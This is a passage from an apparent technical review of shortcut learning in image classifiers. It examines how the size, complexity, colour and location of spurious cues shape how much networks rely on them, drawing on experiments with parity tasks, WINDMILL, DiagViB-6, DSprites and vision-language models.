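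To test whether networks learn such traces, they compressed every ImageNet training image again with one of 22 settings of the JPEG format. They assigned one setting to each class, and then varied how many of its images used that setting and how many used a random one. They trained a new ResNet-50 for each level of correlation. To measure reliance, they classified test images by finding the most similar training images, under two conditions. In one, the test image had the same compression as training images of the correct class, and in the other it had the same compression as those of the wrong classes. Then

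distraction = |accuracy in the first condition − accuracy in the second|.

A network that ignores compression has a distraction of 0. Distraction grew as the correlation became stronger. When the correlation was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images compressed the same way as the training images. The networks also became better at identifying the camera's manufacturer and aperture, although the experimenters had changed only the compression.

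They found a similar effect with natural camera traces. From a large collection of captioned web images, they selected three sets of 6.4 million images each, with weak, medium and strong correlations between camera settings and subjects. Networks trained on the set with the strongest correlations were consistently the most affected by the camera traces.

The formula *a*√*n* does not explain these results, although the traces are faint and cover the whole picture. Compression changes each photograph differently depending on its content, so a weighted sum has no fixed pattern to add up. The network has to detect local signs of compression, such as a loss of fine detail, and can then combine these signs from across the picture. A larger area could still help by giving the network more places to find them. Stojnić and colleagues varied how well the traces predicted the subject, but not how much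 of the picture contained them, so their experiments do not measure the effect of area.

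## The complexity of the cue

A small cue, like a code made of a few symbols, can be more complex than a large one, like a clear sky. Researchers measure complexity in several ways, and a cue that is simple by one measure can be complex by another.

| Meaning of complexity | Measure | Simple cue | Complex cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of the function | Number of input values the function combines | One value | The product of ten values |
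| Nesting | Number of nonlinear layers that hide the feature | No layers | Several layers |
| Patterns per label | Number of different patterns that stand for one label | One background for every 3 | 64 backgrounds for every 3 |
| Visual detail | Amount of fine structure left after blurring | Blurred scenery | Sharp scenery |
| Spatial frequency | How quickly brightness changes across the parts of the picture that carry the cue | Gradual shading | A fine weave |

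Training time is a more general measure of complexity because it applies whatever makes the cue hard to learn. A researcher trains a network on the cue alone and records how long the network takes to learn it.

### Two cues with the same number of pixels

Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, used training time to compare two cues of 27 pixels each. They drew black-and-white images of 30 by 30 pixels in three classes. One cue was a scatter of dots, spread evenly in the first class, gathered in the centre in the second and in a corner in the third. The other was a set of three symbols at random positions, with a different combination for each class: one plus and two crosses, two pluses and one cross, or three pluses.

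Networks needed about 95 passes through the data to learn the scatter alone and about 849 to learn the code alone. When both cues were present and always correct, a network with 100 hidden neurons learned only the scatter. It then classified 96.2% of images correctly from the scatter alone, but only 33.3% from the code alone, which is no better than guessing. The same kind of network reached 100% when it trained on the code alone, so it was able to learn the code.

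Wolnitza and Dellen then gave 23% of the images a scatter from the wrong class. Networks trained on these images learned both cues, reaching 77.4% accuracy from the scatter alone and 85.0% from the symbols alone. The scatter, which is the simpler cue, displaced the symbols only when it was enough to classify almost every image correctly.

These networks were fully connected, so they had no built-in way to recognise the same symbol in different positions. A convolutional network would probably learn the code faster. Training time therefore measures how hard a cue is for one type of network, and which of two cues is harder could change with another type.

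### Parity and staircase functions

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) replaced pictures with lists of bits, each +1 or −1, so that they could set a cue's complexity before training instead of measuring it afterwards. The core feature is a function of some of the bits, the cue is a function of others, and the rest are noise. The degree of each function is the number of bits in it.

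They used two types of function. With three bits, these are

parity = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × *x*₃

staircase = +1 if *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ is at least 0, and −1 otherwise.

For the bits −1, +1, −1, the parity is (−1) × (+1) × (−1) = +1. The staircase is the sum of its three terms, (−1) + (−1) + (+1) = −1.

Knowing any two bits of a three-bit parity function doesn't help predict the answer, because changing the remaining bit reverses it. For the staircase, the first bit alone gives the right answer for six of the eight combinations, so a network can learn the function one term at a time, starting with *x*₁. The computation needed to learn a parity function grows exponentially with its degree, but only polynomially for a staircase. Qiu and colleagues consider the staircase closer to real pictures, in which learning simple features helps a network learn harder ones.

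The label always equals the core function, so the core feature has a predictivity of 1. The cue's predictivity is a separate number, λ, which is the probability that the cue function equals the label. At λ = 0.5, the cue carries no information. For each example, the procedure first selects whether the core and cue functions agree, with probability λ, and then draws a random list of bits that satisfies that choice. Cues of degree 4 and degree 9 can both match the label 90% of the time, so any difference between their effects comes from the degree.

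### How a simple cue delays the core feature

Qiu and colleagues trained a small network with 100 hidden neurons on a continuous supply of new examples. They tested it on data in which the cue did not predict the label, using

core correlation = share of correct predictions − share of wrong predictions.

They counted how long the network took to reach a core correlation of 0.95, which means 97.5% of predictions were correct.

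Simpler cues delayed learning of the core feature more. The relation was nonlinear, and even a cue almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. The cue's predictivity, λ, had little effect until it reached about 0.8, after which training time rose sharply. A mathematical analysis in the same paper also predicts that a model learns the core feature more slowly once it has learned the cue.

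With unlimited data, the cue delayed learning, but the network eventually learned the core function perfectly, even at λ = 0.99. With a fixed set of examples, slower learning also led to worse final performance. Many networks trained on 20,000 parity examples ended with a low core correlation, and the result depended heavily on their random starting weights. Staircase functions gave steadier results across repeated runs and showed the effect of the cue's simplicity more clearly.

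Most image datasets have a fixed size, so the second case applies to them. A simple cue can cause a network to learn the core feature poorly, even if more data would have corrected the problem.

### Whether the cue's weights persist

A network can learn the core feature and still retain information about the cue. To test for this, Qiu and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network to predict the cue, using balanced data. If the retrained layer predicts the cue accurately, the earlier layers still contain that information.

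The experiments used parity functions, with a cue of degree 4 and a core feature of degree 10. When λ was about 0.6, the cue faded as the network learned the core feature. When λ was high, the cue remained after long training, even with regularisation, which penalises unnecessary weights. The neurons divided into two groups, one with large weights on the cue's bits and the other on the core bits.

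The cue neurons still affected the output. In the parity task, the average last-layer weight was 1.53 for core neurons and 0.97 for cue neurons. Retraining the last layer on balanced data to predict the label reduced these averages to 0.57 and 0.01, so the network could almost entirely stop using the cue without relearning its other features.

Qiu and colleagues report that cues simpler than the core feature persist most noticeably. However, their main test of persistence varies λ while keeping both degrees fixed, so it is stronger evidence about predictivity than about complexity.

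### Digits and clothes as cues

The image version of this experiment joins two pictures into one, like the halves of a domino. The core feature is a truck or an automobile from CIFAR-10, and the cue is a picture from one of three pairs, in order of rising difficulty:

- a handwritten 0 or 1
- a handwritten 7 or 9
- a dress or a coat, from a collection of small clothing pictures called Fashion-MNIST.

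Qiu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights and found that harder cues reduced its final performance on vehicles less. When they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, the cue's difficulty made little difference. The cue had a predictivity of 0.95 in each case.

The pairs are ordered by how hard they are to tell apart, because degree can't be counted for images such as coats. The pairs also differ in size, but size does not easily explain the result. Clothes generally cover more pixels than handwritten digits, so they should have done the most damage if size were the main influence.

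### Debiasing methods and harder cues

A cue that does less damage can still be harder to remove. Many debiasing methods must work without labels showing which images contain the cue. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a first model for a short time, on the assumption that it will learn the cue before the core feature. The images this model misclassifies should then be those in which the cue doesn't match the label, so the method gives them extra weight when training a second model. SPARE also uses a model from early in training, to sort the training images into groups.

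Qiu and colleagues checked whether the methods found the right images, using

Jaccard score = images both selected and in the minority group ÷ images selected or in the minority group.

If the minority group has 100 images and a method selects 150, including 60 from that group, the score is 60 ÷ 190, or about 0.32. A perfect selection scores 1.

The methods worked when the cue was much simpler than the core feature, as in the parity task. Qiu and colleagues also ran two harder tests. In one, a staircase cue of degree 10 accompanied a core staircase of degree 14, with 60,000 examples and a λ of 0.9. In the other, the core feature was a cat or a dog and the cue was a truck or an automobile, with a λ of 0.95. The Jaccard scores stayed below 0.5 no matter when the researchers stopped training the first model. Even with the best selection, the second model's worst-group accuracy was only 42% on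 the staircases and 53% on the animals, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Methods that use an early model's mistakes to detect the cue fail when the cue and the core feature are similarly complex, because the network learns both at the same time. Qiu and colleagues argue that this problem does not show up on common benchmarks, including Waterbirds, because their cues are much simpler than their core features.

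### Nesting

A feature can also be hard to read because of how the input encodes it. Hermann and colleagues tested this with nesting, the random nonlinear layers in their two-feature setting. They amplified the cue and the core feature equally, but increased the number of layers around the core feature and added none to the cue. The core feature's predictivity stayed at 0.90, while the cue's varied. Networks preferred the cue to the deeply nested core feature, as measured by shortcut bias. Nesting could not change the optimal classifier's decisions because that classifier worked directly from the hidden numbers.

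This shows that a difference in nesting creates a bias when both features are equally strong in the input. The cue was never the nested feature, so the result does not directly show that hiding a cue in more layers would keep a network from learning it. The averages also come from only three runs. Finally, there is no way to count the layers that hide a lake in a photograph, whereas in artificial data the researcher chooses the number.

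### Many backgrounds for one label

The number of patterns per label is easier to control in pictures. In the bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Delft University of Technology), Hidayat (2026) placed black silhouettes of handwritten digits on photographs from CIFAR-10. Each digit had its own set of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 background photographs. No two digits shared a background, so the background had a predictivity of 1 throughout, and it covered the same area in every version.

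With one background per digit, a network needs to recognise only ten photographs to classify every image, but with 64 per digit it needs to recognise 640 and learn which digit each belongs to. The photographs for each digit have little else in common, because Hidayat chose them without regard to their subject.

The test images used the same backgrounds but paired them with the wrong digits. Hidayat measured accuracy on the digit and also

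background-follow rate = share of images for which the network predicts the background's digit.

LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 62,000 weights, almost always followed the background when there were very few backgrounds. Its accuracy was 37.5% with four backgrounds per digit, 71.3% with eight and over 91% with 32. With eight, it followed the background on 26.9% of the images, which was about 94% of the 28.7% it misclassified. A version trained on digits without backgrounds reached about 94% accuracy, so the digit silhouettes were clear enough to classify.

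The turning point depended on how training scored errors. These figures come from networks trained with squared error. With cross-entropy, which is more common for classification, accuracy with eight backgrounds was 33.1 points lower. A cue therefore does not always become harmless above eight backgrounds.

Adding backgrounds also makes each one rarer. MNIST has roughly 5,400 training images for its least common digit, so a single background would appear in all of them, while each of 64 backgrounds would appear in about 85. The fall in reliance could come from more patterns to learn, fewer examples of each, or both. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to increase the number of training images along with the number of backgrounds.

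### Visual detail and spatial frequency

Detail can make a cue easier for a network to use, even though it may make the picture look more complex to a person. Hermann and colleagues blurred the backgrounds of Waterbirds images in steps while leaving the birds sharp. The more they blurred the backgrounds, the more the networks relied on the bird.

If visual simplicity made a cue more available, blurring the background should have had the opposite effect. Blurring probably makes the background harder to recognise because it removes details such as ripples and leaves, which help to distinguish water from forest. It may also make the background less predictive, as blanking out squares may have done. The amount of visual detail in a cue is therefore a poor proxy for the complexity of the function that detects it.

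Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with low spatial frequencies for gradual changes in brightness and high spatial frequencies for fine detail. Blurring removes the high frequencies. Researchers can also remove selected frequencies and turn the rest back into a picture.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class. Their method divides an image's frequencies into patches, tries random selections of 60% of the patches, and keeps the selections that give the lowest error for each class. It then repeats this within the best selections, using smaller patches. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remain (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05). A class counts as having a frequency shortcut if a network still recognises a large share of its images from these frequencies alone.

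They found such classes in both convolutional networks and transformers trained on ImageNet. In the most extreme class, "window screen", a ResNet-18 recognised 66% of ordinary pictures but 94% of the pictures that kept only the selected frequencies. Most of the shortcuts corresponded to textures.

Wang and colleagues also found that classes with frequency shortcuts did better than classes without them on ordinary photographs and on photographs with noise, blur or weather effects, which largely keep the texture. Classes with shortcuts did worse on paintings, cartoons and toys, where the texture is missing or different.

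These results show that a narrow band of frequencies can be enough for recognition, but not that those frequencies are spurious, since a fine mesh is part of what makes an object a window screen. The test also uses only pictures of the class in question, so it does not count false alarms. A filter that made every photograph look like a window screen would still score well. Wang and colleagues studied networks that had already been trained, so they did not measure how changing the frequencies of a cue in the training data would affect reliance on it.

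In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed an increasing number of the lowest frequencies from both the training and test images, and trained new networks at each step. They used tasks in which texture matters more than an object's outline, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground.

Networks trained on unfiltered images relied mostly on a few low frequencies, although the higher ones predicted the label better. Şirin and colleagues attribute the low-frequency cues to shading and camera effects. Removing low frequencies improved accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary test images and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog. On CIFAR-10, where the outline of the object matters more, it improved accuracy by only 0.6%, while accuracy varied by 0.3% between runs.

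Low frequencies also account for most of the variation in a photograph's pixel values, so a network might learn them first because they are strong, because they are simple, or both. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving a low-frequency cue and a high-frequency cue the same strength. Low frequencies are not always the shortcut, since blurring the Waterbirds backgrounds preserved their low frequencies but still reduced reliance on the backgrounds.

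### Complexity relative to the core feature

A complex cue may still be much easier to learn than the core feature. If a model's reliance on the cue depends only on their relative difficulty, making the core feature harder to learn should increase that reliance even if the cue stays the same.

Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, tested this with an artificial dataset called WINDMILL. Each example is a point in a circle of radius 2. The circle contains arms like a windmill's that alternate between two classes, and the network has to predict the class of the arm each point is in. The cue is the point's distance from the centre. In most of the training data, one class lies in the inner half of the circle and the other in the outer half. In the rest, distance is unrelated to class.

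A parameter called λ_off (unrelated to the λ of Qiu and colleagues) bends the arms. At distance *R* from the centre, an arm turns by

angle = 30° × sin(π × λ_off × *R* ÷ 2).

At λ_off = 0, the arms are straight. At λ_off = 2, each arm bends to one side and then the other between the centre and the rim, and higher values add more bends. The bends make the boundary between the classes more complicated but don't change the boundary between the inner and outer halves.

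Sreekumar and Boddeti measured reliance as the relative fall in accuracy when distance no longer indicated the class. For networks of the same size, reliance rose as the arms became more bent. The complexity of the core feature therefore affects reliance on a cue even when the cue's complexity stays the same.

They also measured how strongly the network's internal features for the class depended on those for the distance. This dependence could be strong even when the arms were nearly straight and accuracy hardly fell. As in the parity experiments, a network can contain information about a cue even if the cue causes few errors.

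A cue's complexity therefore means little unless it is compared with the core feature's, as the objection says. But the cue's own complexity still matters, because both Qiu and colleagues and Hidayat kept the core feature the same and found that models' reliance on the cue changed when the cue did. None of these experiments made the cue and the core feature harder by the same amount, so they don't show whether only the difference in complexity matters.

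### When networks learn a complex cue

Networks can learn a complex cue if the core feature is also hard to learn. In the test where the core feature was a cat or a dog, the cue was a truck or an automobile, which had been the core feature in the easier domino images. This cue still made the networks substantially worse at learning the animals.

A large network can also learn cues that a small one cannot. Hidayat trained two larger networks with eight backgrounds per digit. LeNet reached 71.3% accuracy, but a network with about 175,000 weights reached 13.0% and one with about 369,000 reached 26.6%. The larger networks probably did worse because they could memorise more backgrounds. Hidayat left out runs that failed to learn the original training task. These included half of the 175,000-weight network's runs with 64 backgrounds, but none of its runs with eight.

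In WINDMILL, larger networks relied less on the cue. This is compatible with Hidayat's result, because extra capacity helped with the harder part of each task, which was learning the core feature in WINDMILL and memorising the backgrounds in Hidayat's task.

More training data can also make a complex cue worth learning. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule with fewer exceptions saves space for every image, but a complicated rule takes more space to write down. They compare rules by

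total cost = bits needed to describe the rule + number of images × extra bits per image,

where the extra bits are the cost of the rule's imperfect predictions.

One test uses handwritten digits, which the network has to classify as below or above 5. The simple cue is colour, and the complex cue is a watermark in the rightmost column of pixels, drawn from a bank of random patterns. Each source of images has its own bank, and a larger bank means more patterns to memorise. The watermark identifies the source, which helps to predict the label.

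To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.3 extra bits per image, a shape rule takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.1 extra bits per image, and a rule that also uses the watermark takes 5,000 bits and needs no extra bits.

| Training images | Colour rule | Shape rule | Rule with watermark | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 700 | 1,200 | 5,000 | Colour |
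| 10,000 | 3,100 | 2,000 | 5,000 | Shape |
| 100,000 | 30,100 | 11,000 | 5,000 | Watermark |

The theory predicts that a model will use the shape rule when it is trained on between 4,500 and 40,000 images. With fewer images, there is too little data to justify a rule more complicated than colour, and with more, there is enough to justify memorising the watermark. Marty and colleagues report that neural networks switched between features in the predicted order. More data can therefore end a model's reliance on a simple cue and later make it rely on a complex one, if the complex cue adds information that the core feature does not provide.

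## The colour of the cue

In the digit experiment by Marty and colleagues, colour was the simple cue and the watermark was the complex one. Other researchers have also found that networks readily rely on colour. Saying that networks "prefer colour" can mean either that they rely on colour more than on other kinds of cue, such as shape or texture, or that they learn a cue more strongly in one colour than in another, such as a red watermark more than a grey one. Researchers have compared kinds of cue in detail but have done little to compare individual colours.

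### Colour against shape, size and orientation

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared kinds of cue by making them equally predictive. In its training sets, all the cues change together. For example, every image might show a small red triangle (label 1), a medium green square (label 2) or a large blue ellipse (label 3). A network can learn these labels from colour, shape or size. The label it then gives a large green triangle shows which cue it used, because the shape indicates label 1, the colour label 2 and the size label 3.

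Their measure is

unbiased accuracy for a cue = share of test images for which the network predicts the label that the cue indicates,

where the test images contain every combination of the cues equally often. With two cues and three labels, there are nine combinations. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for shape, because colour and shape indicate the same label in three of the nine. A score of 33.3% therefore means that the network ignores the cue.

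Scimeca and colleagues took images of simple shapes on a black background from the DSprites dataset and coloured the shapes white, red, green or blue. They trained a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer (a network that divides an image into patches and relates them), each from ten starting points. All three scored nearly 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer did not use scale, shape or orientation, while the ResNet-20 made some use of scale, then shape, then orientation. When colour no longer predicted the label, scale became the dominant cue.

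Scimeca and colleagues repeated the test on UTKFace, a set of about 33,000 photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. All three types of network relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, although no cue dominated as colour had in DSprites. Scimeca and colleagues conclude that networks tend to rely on skin colour, but they didn't alter skin colour in the photographs, and the ethnicity labels also correlate with other facial features. The three labelled cues together did not fully explain the networks' predictions, so the networks probably also used an unlabelled cue.

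In an earlier paper, *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found a similar order with a different measure. They trained networks on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly, then tested how accurately they could read each feature from the network's internal layers. In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks, so colour had an advantage before learning began. Training sometimes made the weaker feature harder to read than before.

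### Six visual factors

"Colour" combines hue (the position on the colour wheel) and lightness. *DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) varied hue and lightness separately, along with position, scale, shape and texture. Each image shows a handwritten digit filled with a texture in two shades of one hue, on a grey background.

For each pair of factors, they trained networks to predict one factor while the other matched it perfectly. They then tested the networks on images in which the two no longer matched. A network that had learned only the competing factor would score 0%. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18, averaged over the five possible competing factors.

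| Factor to predict | Accuracy without a competing cue | Accuracy when a competing cue conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 100% | 100% |
| Hue | 100% | 74% |
| Lightness | 99% | 57% |
| Shape | 100% | 41% |
| Scale | 99% | 33% |
| Texture | 62% | 2% |

Hue comes second. Its average includes a score of 0% against its strongest competitor, so it scored more than 90% on average against the other four. Texture was hard to learn even without competition, which helps explain why it came last.

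These differences shrank when a few training images broke the match between hue and the digit's shape. The ResNet-18 scored 0% for shape on the conflicting images when hue always matched shape in training, but 98% when 5% of the training images broke the match. Networks may therefore rely almost completely on colour when it is a perfect predictor and much less when there are a few exceptions, at least in images as simple as these.

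Pretraining changed the order. Eulig and colleagues also took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer. It averaged 85% for hue and 68% for position, and used hue as a shortcut when it was supposed to predict position. They suggest that classifying ImageNet images does little to make a network encode where an object is.

Eulig and colleagues warn that their ranking does not show how strong each factor is in general, because they chose the classes by intuition. Three very different hues are easier to distinguish than three similar ones, and the same applies to sizes. A comparison with the DSprites results supports the warning. The ResNet-20 in the DSprites experiments relied more on scale than on shape, whereas Eulig and colleagues' ResNet-18 resisted competing cues better when predicting shape than when predicting scale.

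### Equal numbers of pixels

Models favoured colour over shape in all these experiments, but Wolff and Wolff found no general preference for colour, shape or texture in their pairs matrix once the features had about the same number of pixels. Much of the disagreement could come from how the experiments present colour. Wolff and Wolff drew it as a separate object, a coloured circle, so they could set its size independently. In DSprites and DiagViB-6, colour and shape belong to the same object. Every pixel of that object shows its colour, while its shape is visible mainly in the pixels along its edge.

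For example, a solid square 20 pixels wide has 400 coloured pixels, 76 of them along the edge. A square 40 pixels wide has 1,600, with 156 along the edge. The colour covers about five times as many pixels as the outline in the small square and about ten times as many in the large one.

Wolff and Wolff found evidence for this explanation with texture, which also fills an object. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a shape preference of 0.21 on the shape-texture cue-conflict pictures. This rose to 0.66 when they removed the texture outside the object, and to 0.88 when they also halved the object's size. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test with colour.

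Colour also varied less than shape in DSprites. Each of the four colours was always the same, while a shape could appear at different positions. Its size and angle could also vary unless the experiment tied them to the label. Wolff and Wolff kept such variation low for all their features.

Scimeca and colleagues explain their results by complexity instead. To learn a cue with less than 1% training error, a ResNet-20 needed about 1,200 weights for colour, 4,600 for scale, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. The full-sized ResNet-20 relied on the cues in the same order. But colour also had more pixels and less variation than shape, so the match does not show that complexity was the cause.

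The findings are compatible because the experiments tested different things. The experiments with DSprites and DiagViB-6 show which property networks use when a single object has all of them, while the pairs matrix shows what networks do when separate features have about the same number of pixels. The explanations do conflict, because if colour were a stronger cue just because it takes less computation to detect, it should have kept some advantage in the pairs matrix. However, the three shapes there may have been too simple for complexity to matter.

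The evidence therefore suggests that colour is a strong cue because it usually fills an object and varies little across it, not because networks are especially biased towards it. A researcher could test this by colouring only a small patch of each object, with as many pixels as the object's outline, and checking whether networks still rely on colour more than shape.

### Varying and overlapping hues

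Wolff and Wolff also changed the hue of one feature, the blue circle, while keeping all pixel counts constant. In one series, they shifted its hue by a random amount in each training and test image. Preference for the circle fell roughly linearly as the range of hues widened.

Varying a cue's hue is different from making its colour a less reliable guide to the label. In this experiment, the circle appeared in every training image of its class, but its shade varied. Marty and colleagues instead changed the reliability, by making the colour of their digits match the label less often. Networks then needed less training data to switch from colour to the digit's shape. A study that reports only how often a colour matches the label omits variation in shade, which also affects how much a model relies on the cue.

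In another series, Wolff and Wolff blended the blue circle towards the green of another circle. Preference for both fell, again roughly linearly, although the green circle had not changed. A turquoise circle is hard to tell from a green one, and blue and green belong to different classes in eight of their nine datasets. A colour's strength as a cue therefore depends on the other colours in the dataset. A blue watermark on one class would probably be a weaker cue if another class had a turquoise one.

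These experiments do not show whether blue is a stronger cue than red. Wolff and Wolff used four colours across three sizes, but varied the hue at only one size. Many other experiments cannot compare colours because the cue is the difference between two colours. Mohammad and Younis, for example, tinted ships' hulls red for one label and blue for the other, so their flip rate measures reliance on the two colours together.

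### Contrast with the surroundings

Changing a cue's colour usually changes its contrast as well, meaning how much its pixels differ from those around it. A simple measure uses the red, green and blue values of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1:

contrast = √(difference in red² + difference in green² + difference in blue²).

Pure red has the values (1, 0, 0), yellow (1, 1, 0) and white (1, 1, 1). Their contrast depends on the background.

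| Colour of the cue | On black | On pure green | On white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Yellow | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| White | 1.73 | 1.41 | 0 |

A yellow mark has more contrast than a red one on a black background, but less on a green or white one. For a solid mark on a plain background, contrast replaces *a* in the formula *a*√*n*, so a yellow mark on black changes the image as much as a red mark with twice as many pixels. If a network relied more on the yellow mark than on a red one, the reason could be its hue or just its greater contrast.

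No published study appears to vary a watermark's colour while holding its contrast fixed, so there is no good evidence on whether a red watermark is a stronger cue than a blue or grey one. An experiment could add a fixed amount, such as 0.2, to the red, green or blue value of every pixel under the mark, and train new networks on each version. All three versions would change the image by the same amount, except where a value was already close to 1. But photographs don't vary equally in red, green and blue, so a mark in the channel that varies least would have the highest signal-to-noise ratio.

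### Backgrounds without colour

Hermann and colleagues found direct evidence that a background's colour affects how strongly a model relies on it. They converted the backgrounds of Waterbirds images to greyscale, left the birds in colour, and trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights on either the grey or the coloured version. Networks trained with grey backgrounds were more accurate on incongruent images, so they relied less on the background, even though the background covered the same area in both versions.

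One possible reason is that networks use colour to detect the background, since water is often blue and forest is often green. Removing colour, like blanking out squares, may also have made the background less predictive. Or a coloured bird may stand out more against grey scenery, which would make the core feature more available. Converting the birds to greyscale too would test this third explanation. To test the effect of predictivity, a researcher could keep the backgrounds in colour but give land and water the same range of hues.

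The experiment also compares only full colour with no colour. It shows that a background's colour can increase a model's reliance on that background, but not how much colour is needed or whether blue water is a stronger cue than brown water.

### Colour in pretrained networks

Most recent tests use already trained models, so they do not measure how strongly a model would learn a new colour cue.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) tested networks and people on 800 ImageNet pictures from 16 broad categories, in colour and in greyscale. In greyscale, a ResNet-50 with standard training kept 92.4% of its original accuracy, a vision transformer kept 97.7%, a version of CLIP kept 98.4% and people kept 99.9%. The most affected network, MobileNetV3, kept 85.9%. These losses may be smaller than usual, because a ResNet-50 had classified most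 of the pictures with high confidence.

Colour mattered more in other fields. Burgert and colleagues trained new networks on medical images and on aerial and satellite photographs. Converting the images to greyscale greatly reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets and notably reduced it on the aerial and satellite ones. This reliance on colour is not necessarily shortcut learning, since the colour of a skin lesion or a stained tissue sample can be evidence for a diagnosis.

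The small effect of colour on ordinary photographs is compatible with the nearly complete reliance on it in DSprites, because colour predicted the label perfectly in DSprites, whereas many ImageNet classes share the same colours. *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (Ge, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) trained separate networks on shape, texture and colour information from selected ImageNet classes. On 17 classes chosen for their distinctive colours, the colour network reached 82% accuracy and the shape network 70%. On classes chosen for their distinctive shapes, the colour network reached 71% and the shape network 90%.

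Burgert and colleagues draw a related distinction between preference and reliance. When two cues conflict, a network may follow one because it is conspicuous, yet hardly rely on it in ordinary pictures. When they altered both shape and texture in ordinary photographs, leaving mostly colour information, networks lost nearly all their accuracy.

A small loss of accuracy on greyscale images could mean that a network ignores colour, or that the grey picture still contains nearly everything that distinguishes the classes. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) did not test greyscale, but it describes the same problem for shape and texture. The loss depends both on how much the network relied on the feature and on how much information about the class the change removed. An unmatched comparison of blurring and distortion pointed to stronger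 reliance on shape, but when the two were matched for lost information, the results showed stronger reliance on texture.

### Colour in vision-language models

Vision-language models sometimes favour text over colour. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) adapts the Stroop test from psychology, in which a word such as "red" appears in ink of another colour. CLIP, SigLIP-2 and several text-generating models overwhelmingly followed the word rather than the ink colour. In more realistic generated images, such as a green stop sign, CLIP followed the word when text dominated the picture, and the colour when the picture contained an icon or a strongly coloured area. For these models, a watermark's wording could therefore matter more than its colour, especially if the text is prominent.

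The colour around a small mark can also override the mark's own colour. In an example from *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), a model called a digit green because the area around it was green. Its answer stayed the same when the researchers recoloured the digit blue, but changed when they recoloured the surroundings. Most of the models' colour errors in that set of images also matched the surrounding colour. Models might misjudge the colour of a thin-lettered watermark in the same way, since each image patch would contain more background than letter.

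A vision-language model can still use what it has learned about colour when a picture is greyscale. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026), three models had to name the colour in greyscale pictures of 708 kinds of object. The correct answer was always grey, but no model gave it for more than 23.4% of the objects. The researchers suggest that the models may have answered with the object's typical colour or favoured certain answers. Converting pictures to greyscale is therefore a less reliable way to remove a colour cue for these models than for an ordinary classifier. However, in *ColorBench* (2025), a set of tests of how such models perceive colour, greyscale sometimes improved accuracy on optical illusions and camouflaged objects, where colour can be misleading.

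Of these tests, *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026) comes closest to comparing individual colours. It asked vision-language models to rate the sentiment of text in an image. Compared with black text on white, one model's score rose by up to 0.42 when positive words were green or blue, and fell by up to 0.48 when negative words were red. Colouring a few words also makes them stand out, so part of the effect could come from emphasising the positive or negative words rather than from the particular colour. A separate analysis of CLIP's internal representations found systematic shifts with hue. These shifts probably reflect associations the models learned in earlier training, such as red with danger, and they do not show that a network would learn a red watermark more strongly than a green one.

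## The location of the cue

The location of a cue covers four questions: whether the cue always appears in the same place, where that place is, whether the cue overlaps the object, and whether its position itself indicates the label. Most researchers keep the cue in one place, so there is less evidence on location than on size or complexity.

### Position as the cue

In the star-and-moon example of Geirhos and colleagues, the cue was the position of the shape itself rather than an added mark. Each shape appeared in two diagonally opposite corners, so neither vertical nor horizontal position alone predicted the label. To use the cue, the network had to combine the two, as in a two-bit parity function.

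The network was fully connected, so it had separate weights for every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network's design would prevent this shortcut. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. If the object moves, the response moves with it. Many networks then average the responses over the whole picture or take the maximum, which should discard the object's position.

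Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that this reasoning fails at the edges of the picture. They placed the same patch in either the top left or the bottom right corner and trained a network to tell the two locations apart. The network had one convolutional layer with a single 5 by 5 filter, followed by a maximum over the whole picture. It classified the location perfectly.

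A single row of pixels shows how a filter's maximum response can depend on a cue's location. Suppose the filter is five pixels wide, with a weight of 1 on its rightmost pixel and 0 on the rest, so it responds to whatever lies two pixels to the right of its centre. If a bright pixel is at the right end of the row, the response is 1 when the filter is centred two pixels to the left of it. If the bright pixel is at the left end, the filter would have to be centred outside the picture to detect it, and the layer never places it there. The maximum response is therefore 1 for a pixel at the right end and 0 for one at the left end.

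The same effect weakens every filter near the border. Most networks surround the picture with zeros so that they can centre the filter on the outermost pixels. For a filter of width 2*k* + 1, the number of weights that pass over a pixel in position *a* from the edge is

weights used = *a* + *k* if *a* is at most *k*, and 2*k* + 1 otherwise.

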